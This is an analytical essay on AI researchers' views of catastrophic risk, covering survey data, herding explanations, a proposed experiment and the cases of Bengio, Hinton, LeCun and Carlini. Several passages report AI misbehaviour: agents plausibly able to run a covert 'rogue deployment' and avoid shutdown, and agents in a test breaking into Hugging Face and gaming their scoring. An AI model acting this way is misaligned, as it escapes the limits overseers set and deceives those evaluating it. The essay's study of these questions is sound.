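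The institute asked participants how much various events by 2030 would change their estimates, and the answers give one hint of herding. For the sceptics, the most informative event was superforecasters becoming more concerned. For the concerned group, the second most informative was alignment researchers changing their minds, but the median sceptic gave that no weight. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change mainly as a sign that new evidence had appeared, rather than simply defer. That is sensible, but people in an information cascade also treat their colleagues' choices as evidence. The main difference is that each of these participants had already spent between 25 and 100 hours on the question.

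Both groups also cared about whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. One sceptic, whom the report calls Flint, would raise their estimate of the risk only from 1.1% to 1.3% if it happened. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, which still made it one of the best questions anybody found.

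METR's *Progress Report* (2026) comes close to such a finding. It concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. This doesn't settle the question, which was also about whether such a deployment could survive attempts to shut it down. It would be interesting to ask the same 22 people for new estimates now, especially since the Forecasting Research Institute has found that both superforecasters and experts in the earlier tournament underestimated AI progress up to mid-2025. People are often poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later revised their estimates because of policy.

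Field's survey and the collaboration are more compatible than they first appear. Many machine learning researchers seem not to have studied the case, and some people who do study it don't change their minds. So ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, and some of those who dismissed the arguments probably hadn't weighed them. But the survey didn't have respondents study the arguments at length, and the collaboration included hardly any machine learning researchers, so neither shows whether the 63% in Field's survey would have changed their minds if they had read the arguments properly.

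### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to find out. Researchers would invite a random sample of authors from machine learning conferences to a paid project on the future of AI, without mentioning catastrophe, much as Gates did. The pay would have to be high enough to attract busy people, because the limited-time explanation is about them.

A random half of those who accept would spend 20 hours on the core arguments. Half the reading should be by critics, because otherwise the experiment would measure only how persuasive one side is. The remaining participants would spend the same time on a different disputed subject, such as AI's effect on employment, so that both groups get the same money and attention.

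Before and after, everyone would give a probability for each step of the case and for catastrophe itself. They would also write a page explaining to a colleague why they are or aren't worried. The instructions for that page shouldn't list the steps, because the aim is to see whether people raise relevant objections unprompted. Gates's interviewees raised them when asked about one claim at a time.

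Several judges, some worried about AI and some not, would then score the pages without knowing who wrote them or whether they were written before or after the study. They would first decide whether each reply only denies a step or gives a reason against it, and then separately rate how good the reason is. Somebody would have to replace the technical terms with plain words before the judging, since a term like "instrumental convergence" would reveal the author's group. Participants who end up worried should face the same test, to show that they can defend the steps and not just cite famous names.

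| Main reason for shallow replies | Probabilities after study | Replies after study |
|---|---|---|
| Limited time | Often move a lot, up or down | Address particular steps |
| Low prior plausibility | Stay low | Describe the case accurately, but may still rest on how unlikely the conclusion seems |
| Norm against speculation | Move little without new experiments | Still say that nobody can know |
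| Public debate | No particular prediction | Little better, because private replies were already good |
| Information cascade | Often move, up or down | Address particular steps |

Limited time and a cascade lead to the same results in this table, so the experiment needs another step to distinguish them. Before any reading, a random half of each group could learn how worried the other participants had said they were. Participants who had been following the crowd, especially those who had misjudged what it thought, have more reason to change their estimates on hearing this than those who had just been too busy to look.

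About 120 people, split evenly into two groups, would be enough for the experiment. If 40% of the comparison group's replies addressed a step in the argument, and studying the arguments raised this to 65%, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying each person $100 an hour for 20 hours would cost $240,000 in total.

Dropouts could still bias the result. Suppose 24 of the 60 people in the study group end up worried and 36 don't, but 12 of the unworried quit halfway because they find the reading tiresome. Half of those who finish will be worried, although the true figure is 40%. To prevent this, the researchers would need to keep paying people who stop reading and get final answers from them too. They should also ask everyone again after six months, because agreement at the end of a paid course may fade.

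Finally, the experimenters should measure how far each participant's view moved, as well as the average change. If study convinced some participants and helped others find a flaw in the arguments, the two effects could cancel out in the average. We would expect large changes in both directions if researchers had written shallow rebuttals because they lacked time. Lack of time would be a poor explanation if hardly anyone's view changed and the replies were no better than before.

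## What the change of views after 2023 shows

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a rough substitute for that experiment, which nobody has run. Within a year, almost every machine learning researcher had some reason to reconsider where the field was going. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three 2018 Turing laureates, began to warn of catastrophe, but LeCun, the third, did not. If researchers had dismissed the catastrophe arguments for different reasons, they should have reacted to that year in different ways from one another.

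People who say that researchers "changed their minds" may mean that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner, think catastrophe is more probable, or are willing to say in public what they already thought. These three changes differed greatly in size.

### Dates moved further than probabilities

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading conferences, with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results. Human-level AI here means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

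| | 2016 | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Even chance of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could do every job by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months. The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap between "every task" and "every job" is even larger, and nobody knows why. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed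 a different mix of experts in 2012–13, reported a median date of 2040–2050, about where the AI Impacts series is now. But AI Impacts kept its wording the same, so its drop after 2022 deserves more trust than any single date.

Researchers revised their forecasts for particular abilities much less than their forecast for human-level AI. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so one year might be a tenth or more of the wait, while the thirteen-year shift for human-level AI was about a third of the wait. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their view of any one skill. That could be a change of mood, but a chatbot that does a little of everything is also evidence that ought to change a general outlook.

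The probabilities that researchers gave to catastrophe, however, did not rise between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. By this measure, the field as a whole became, if anything, slightly less worried in the year when Bengio and Hinton began to warn the public.

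This question is useful because it doesn't depend on when such systems are built. Like the core arguments, it begins with "if people build" them. Researchers came to expect the systems thirteen years sooner, but their estimates of how dangerous the systems would be did not rise.

AI Impacts also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. This doubling is misleading because people answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who got this question gave at least 10%, so the median fell at the next common answer down, 5%. Combining the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, about 46.5% gave at least 10% in 2023. According to Portfolio, 51% did in 2024. The median would double if only four or five people in every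 hundred moved from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

A difference of four or five points is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from a change in who answered, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The safest reading is that researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe didn't change detectably through 2023 and rose a little by the end of 2024.

Some opinions had changed before 2023. AI Impacts gave researchers Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is central to the bad-goals step. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, though most didn't think it more valuable to work on now. These ratings were higher than in 2016, but the 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT was released,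 had already shown the same pattern. Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by only four in the next two and a half years. ChatGPT and the warnings from famous researchers in 2023 therefore can't explain the changes that had happened by 2022.

ChatGPT also did little to improve researchers' opinion of worried people. In 2022, 59% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said so in 2023.

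### What people were willing to say

Public speech changed much faster. In May 2023 Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. The same month he and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they kept the statement short because it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks.

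They were describing reputational herding or pluralistic ignorance, and trying to end it by letting researchers see one another's names. But a researcher could sign without having changed her mind. The statement doesn't say that extinction is likely, so someone who had given it a 5% chance since 2016 could sincerely agree that it deserves attention. The statement, like many of the replies to the core arguments, doesn't mention any of the steps in those arguments, so we can't tell from the signatures who had thought them through.

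Researchers can change their public position without changing their private beliefs, as we can see by adjusting the invented numbers used earlier for reputational herding. In that example, a researcher lost 10 points of standing if she endorsed the case and it turned out to be wrong, so she endorsed it only if she thought it more than two-thirds likely to be right. Suppose famous colleagues now endorse it too, and the penalty falls to 2 points. Endorsing is then worth 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability she gives to the case being right, and going along with the dismissal is still worth −*q*. She therefore endorses the case if *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A researcher who had thought all along that the case was 40% likely to be right would switch from dismissing it to endorsing it.

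Something similar may have happened inside the AI companies in 2026. Employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and in September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Within two days, others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke up. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

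Coxon's claim is the most direct testimony of a gap between what researchers say in public and in private. But he is one former employee describing other people, and the gap he describes is between private alarm and measured public language. He doesn't say that researchers who called the danger science fiction secretly believed in it. His former colleagues are also an unusual group that the surveys probably miss. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at academic conferences.

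The interviews that followed have the same limitation. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 current and former employees of three leading companies and has released 12 of the interviews. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade found these people through its own contacts and admits that most of them had something to say. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried and will now say so on camera, but not how many others agree.

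### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for shallow rebuttals differ in what should make people change, and in what should change first.

| Explanation | What should start the change | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | A few prominent defections, or modest public evidence | Private estimates, quickly, as people return to their own impressions |
| Reputational herding or pluralistic ignorance | Respected colleagues speaking up | Public speech, while private estimates stay about the same |
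| Low prior plausibility | More capable systems | Private estimates, to the extent that the low prior came from doubts about capability |
| Limited time | Attention, from the press or from colleagues | Private estimates, up or down, followed by better rebuttals |
| Norm against speculation | Experiments on relevant behaviour | Willingness to discuss the risk, and estimates when results come in |
| Public debate | Nothing in particular | Very little: public replies stay shallow while the debate stays hostile |

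The survey results are some evidence against a field-wide information cascade. By October 2023, researchers had seen public evidence and about as prominent a set of defections as any field could produce. If they had been ignoring their own impressions until then, many should have started relying on those impressions, and the estimates should have shifted and spread out. Instead, the median answer to the question about outcomes did not change, and researchers moved slightly away from both extremes. This result is perhaps three times as likely if most researchers already held their own opinions as if they had been in a cascade. The ratio can't be much higher, because even in a cascade some researchers' own impression would have been that the case for AI catastrophe was unsound, and they would have had no reason to change their estimates.

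Reputational herding explains the change better, since what researchers said changed and their estimates didn't. But it also implies that researchers were privately worried before 2023, and a median estimate of 5% only mildly supports that. Five per cent is high for something that would kill everyone, but a researcher who gives that estimate isn't hiding anything when she tells a reporter that she doesn't expect AI to wipe us out. The researchers who gave 25% or more in 2024, about a quarter of the total, would have had more to hide if their estimates were the same earlier.

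How new evidence affects a low prior depends on why the prior was low. Suppose a researcher thought in 2021 that there was a 50% chance of superhuman AI this century and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrived, for an overall estimate of 5%. A chatbot that writes good prose is evidence that machines can do more than she thought, but it is little evidence about whether they will have bad goals. If ChatGPT raised her first figure to 90% and left the second alone, her overall estimate would rise to 9%. Her answer to a question about extinction within a hundred years would nearly double, but her answer to AI Impacts' question about outcomes would stay the same, because that question is conditional on the machines existing. The surveys roughly fit this pattern, though the direct question that produced the headline 10% has no time limit.

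If researchers gave shallow rebuttals because they had little time, reading the arguments as AI got more attention should have changed their views more than the surveys found. But many probably read headlines instead. Studying the arguments might also have changed researchers' views a lot in both directions, and those changes could cancel out in an average. AI Impacts can't detect them because it surveys a new sample each time instead of following the same people.

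### ChatGPT did several things at once

Researchers spoke up about catastrophe in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but the timing doesn't show whether they had been herding. ChatGPT provided new evidence of what AI could do. It also gave busy people a reason to pay attention, since journalists, students and relatives were all asking about it. And because everybody was talking about human-level AI, researchers could do so without sounding like science fiction fans. All three effects began within weeks of one another, so more public concern in 2023 was about equally probable under a low prior, limited time and reputational herding.

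To separate the effects of capability, attention and permission, we need a period when they moved in different directions. The closest example began in 2024. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by insider.gr, for most of the two years before the summer of 2026 the people predicting catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, and attention went mainly to AI's economic promise and economic dangers. AI systems kept improving during that time.

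If attention or permission had been driving researchers' private estimates, those estimates should have fallen back during the lull. In December 2024, however, the expected date was another five years closer, and the estimates of catastrophe were the same or slightly higher. This is modest evidence that, at least in private, researchers were responding to evidence about AI capabilities. It is only modest because December 2024 was near the start of the lull, and nobody surveyed the same population later, in 2025.

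In the summer of 2026, several events that could have changed researchers' views again happened close together. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In early September, OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model, and days later Coxon resigned and his colleagues began to speak. A researcher who became worried in September might have been responding to the break-in, the model, the headlines or her friends, and might not have known which.

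The break-in bears most directly on the norm against speculation, because it gave researchers an actual case of AI systems escaping the limits people had set for them. The AI100 study's latest report, published in 2026, gives a hint that this norm has loosened. Russell had criticised the study's 2016 report for dismissing superhuman machines without argument. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the new report's main conclusions, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The expert committee has stopped using "science fiction" as a reason to ignore the subject. But the same list singles out cyberattacks and military uses, so the committee may have been thinking more of misuse by people than of machines with goals of their own.

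There is little evidence of opinion after the break-in apart from an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower global progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the two results are compatible with no change in opinion. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% also expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. These results don't show a large change in opinion among ordinary researchers after the summer.

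### Bengio, Hinton, Carlini and LeCun

Individual accounts can at least establish the order of events. Bengio read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. He says he understood the argument about misaligned goals intellectually but carried on as before. He had spent time on the argument, so limited time can't explain his case. He gives other reasons: he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and safety mechanisms seemed difficult to design yet because human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods. The last reason is close to the norm against speculation, and the first two would support a low prior.

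When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, which he calls system 2 abilities, and as far as he could tell OpenAI had achieved this with more computing power and data, without any new principle. This counted against arguments in his own papers that some ingredient was missing. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He recalls that he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

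So the book alone hadn't changed his course, and further reading did so only after the evidence about capability had made the danger seem closer. If an experiment pays researchers to study the arguments, twenty hours of reading may have little effect on someone who thinks the question is a century early.

Bengio also doesn't seem to have copied a colleague. In March 2023, before Hinton left Google, he signed a public letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. But people are bad at recognizing how others influence them, as the smoke experiment suggests, and Bengio himself warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. His main explanation for having looked away is that accepting the danger meant asking whether his life's work was harmful, which was painful. This doesn't fit neatly under any of the explanations for shallow rebuttals.

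Hinton's stated reasons are also mostly about capability. He said in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also argued in a talk at Cambridge that May, in a point Bengio repeats, that machines can share what they learn much faster than people can. People pass on knowledge mainly by talking, at about 39 bits per second, while two copies of the same neural network can exchange their internal settings. A network with a trillion settings of 16 bits each could send all of them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. A thousand copies could therefore each study something different and then share what they learned with all the others.

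This is a reason to expect that machines which reach human level will soon pass it. It supports the assumption that the core arguments start from and makes the control step more plausible, but it isn't evidence about what goals the machines would have. Hinton has argued separately that a system able to set its own subgoals will find that gaining control helps with most of them, which is instrumental convergence. Unlike Bengio, Hinton also left an employer so that he could speak. He said that Google had acted responsibly, so the constraint he described was ordinary tact about his company rather than deference to his field's opinion.

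Nicholas Carlini is a useful case because he is a generation younger and breaks machine learning systems for a living, so he sees their failures first-hand. In a March 2025 essay he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models could outdo human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if they had improved only in ordinary ways, and he asked readers on both sides to widen their error bars. We'd expect this view from someone who began with a low prior and raised it in response to evidence without becoming certain, and he couldn't have simply copied it from either camp. But the essay is mainly about what the systems will be able to do, so it is little evidence of how he judges the steps concerning goals and control.

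LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had the same evidence and received much the same press attention. If attention or permission to speak were enough to produce concern, he should have become concerned too. The clearest intellectual difference is that he had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI. On that view, a better language model is no reason to expect human-level AI soon. He had also said years earlier that people would build in safeguards once they knew what such systems looked like. His unchanged position fits a low prior based on a particular technical view, and it would be fair to ask him which result from a language model would count against that view.

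It also fits less flattering explanations. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for most of this period, and he had defended his position in public for so long that it would have been hard to retreat. Three laureates are far too few to show which explanation is right. Their cases do suggest that whether a researcher became worried in 2023 depended much more on whether they thought ChatGPT was a step towards human-level AI than on whether they had heard the arguments.

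### Sceptical replies since 2023

If researchers had written shallow rebuttals because they were busy, or because nobody took the question seriously enough to answer it properly, they should have written better ones once it got more attention. At least one later rebuttal is much better. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who had earlier objected to estimates of extinction risk, published a long essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect, and think that people can limit its power even if they can't limit its capability.

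They also argue against the paperclip maximiser. They say a system would have to prove itself in settings where mistakes do little harm long before anyone gave it control of something important. A machine that followed its instructions so literally that the results were disastrous would fail there. This is a reason to doubt both the bad-goals step and the control step. The standard reply is that a system clever enough to be dangerous might behave well until it had power.

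The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for both sides. The agents were in a test, a low-stakes setting where people are supposed to catch bad behaviour, and they attacked a real company from inside the test. According to Smartmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and game the scoring. But people found out long before anyone had put such agents in charge of anything vital.

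Narayanan and Kapoor still call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, but they explain that they mean we don't yet know whether the risk is zero and could find out through further research. This is the norm against speculation in its best form, because it encourages researchers to investigate the risk, whereas the older version was a one-line dismissal given to journalists.

Other sceptics' arguments have improved less. In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues examined two popular replies besides the checkpoints argument. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does today, and the other is that the real danger lies in human weakness. The distraction argument is still a shallow rebuttal however carefully a philosopher restates it, because attention to extinction could be a distraction whether or not the three steps are sound. The argument from human weakness blames people,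 but people weak enough to misuse AI might also be weak enough to build a system with bad goals.

The public-debate explanation predicts that such replies would persist, since the argument is as hostile as ever and opinion pieces have not become longer. The best replies may not be new, however. Grace published objections to all three steps before ChatGPT came out, and LeCun had produced five on Facebook in 2019. To show that attention improved the rebuttals, researchers would need to collect replies from, say, 2014 to 2019 and 2023 to 2026, and have judges score them without knowing the dates. Comparing the most famous line of 2015 with the most thorough essay of 2025 exaggerates any improvement, because people remember the worst of the old replies and the best of the new ones.

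### Was the move towards concern a cascade?

A sceptic can argue that herding also explains the change of views in 2023, since researchers may have become worried because Bengio and Hinton did. Those two are among the most cited scientists in the field, and in the cascade model everyone defers to a person whose judgement seems slightly better than their own.

The survey dates are evidence against this for private opinion. In the summer of 2022, before either man had spoken out and before ChatGPT, 48% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. A year later, after both men had appeared on television, 38% did. The 2022 respondents can't have copied the two men's warnings, and people who heard the warnings later don't seem to have adopted them in large numbers.

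The answers are also very scattered. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. They disagreed about policy too. Faster progress would have made 34% most optimistic, slower progress 34%, and the current speed 29%. Following a leader usually makes people's views more alike, so this spread is some evidence against herding. But small groups could still have followed different leaders, as might happen if the members of each laboratory took their opinions from their own professor.

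A better objection from the sceptic is that many worried researchers haven't worked through the core arguments either. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median researcher thought less likely than not. Yet seeking power is central to the core arguments, and most researchers gave extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance. These views can be consistent. Someone who gives power-seeking a 30% chance can easily give disaster a 5% chance, and some respondents will have been thinking of engineered viruses or war. But others may have written down 5% because that is what a reasonable person in their field now says.

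Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still think first about fake videos. But it suggests that many researchers give a probability of extinction only when asked for one, and an opinion like that could easily be based on other people's.

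A cascade is most plausible in public speech. The people who spoke up within two days of Coxon's resignation can't have formed their opinions in that time, so he presumably made it easier for them to speak. Outsiders who judged by the number of people speaking that week would have overestimated how many had changed their minds. Similarly, outsiders who took researchers' silence in 2015 as reassurance may have overestimated how many had looked into the matter and found nothing wrong. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

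AI Impacts could learn much more from its next survey by going back to people who answered an earlier one. Comparing each person's answers would show who had changed their views, whereas the present design can only compare two groups. AI Impacts could also ask those who had changed their views what they read, which systems they tried and whom they talked to, and in what order. Autumn 2023 would have been the best time to ask, but asking soon would still be better than waiting until people have settled on a story about 2026.
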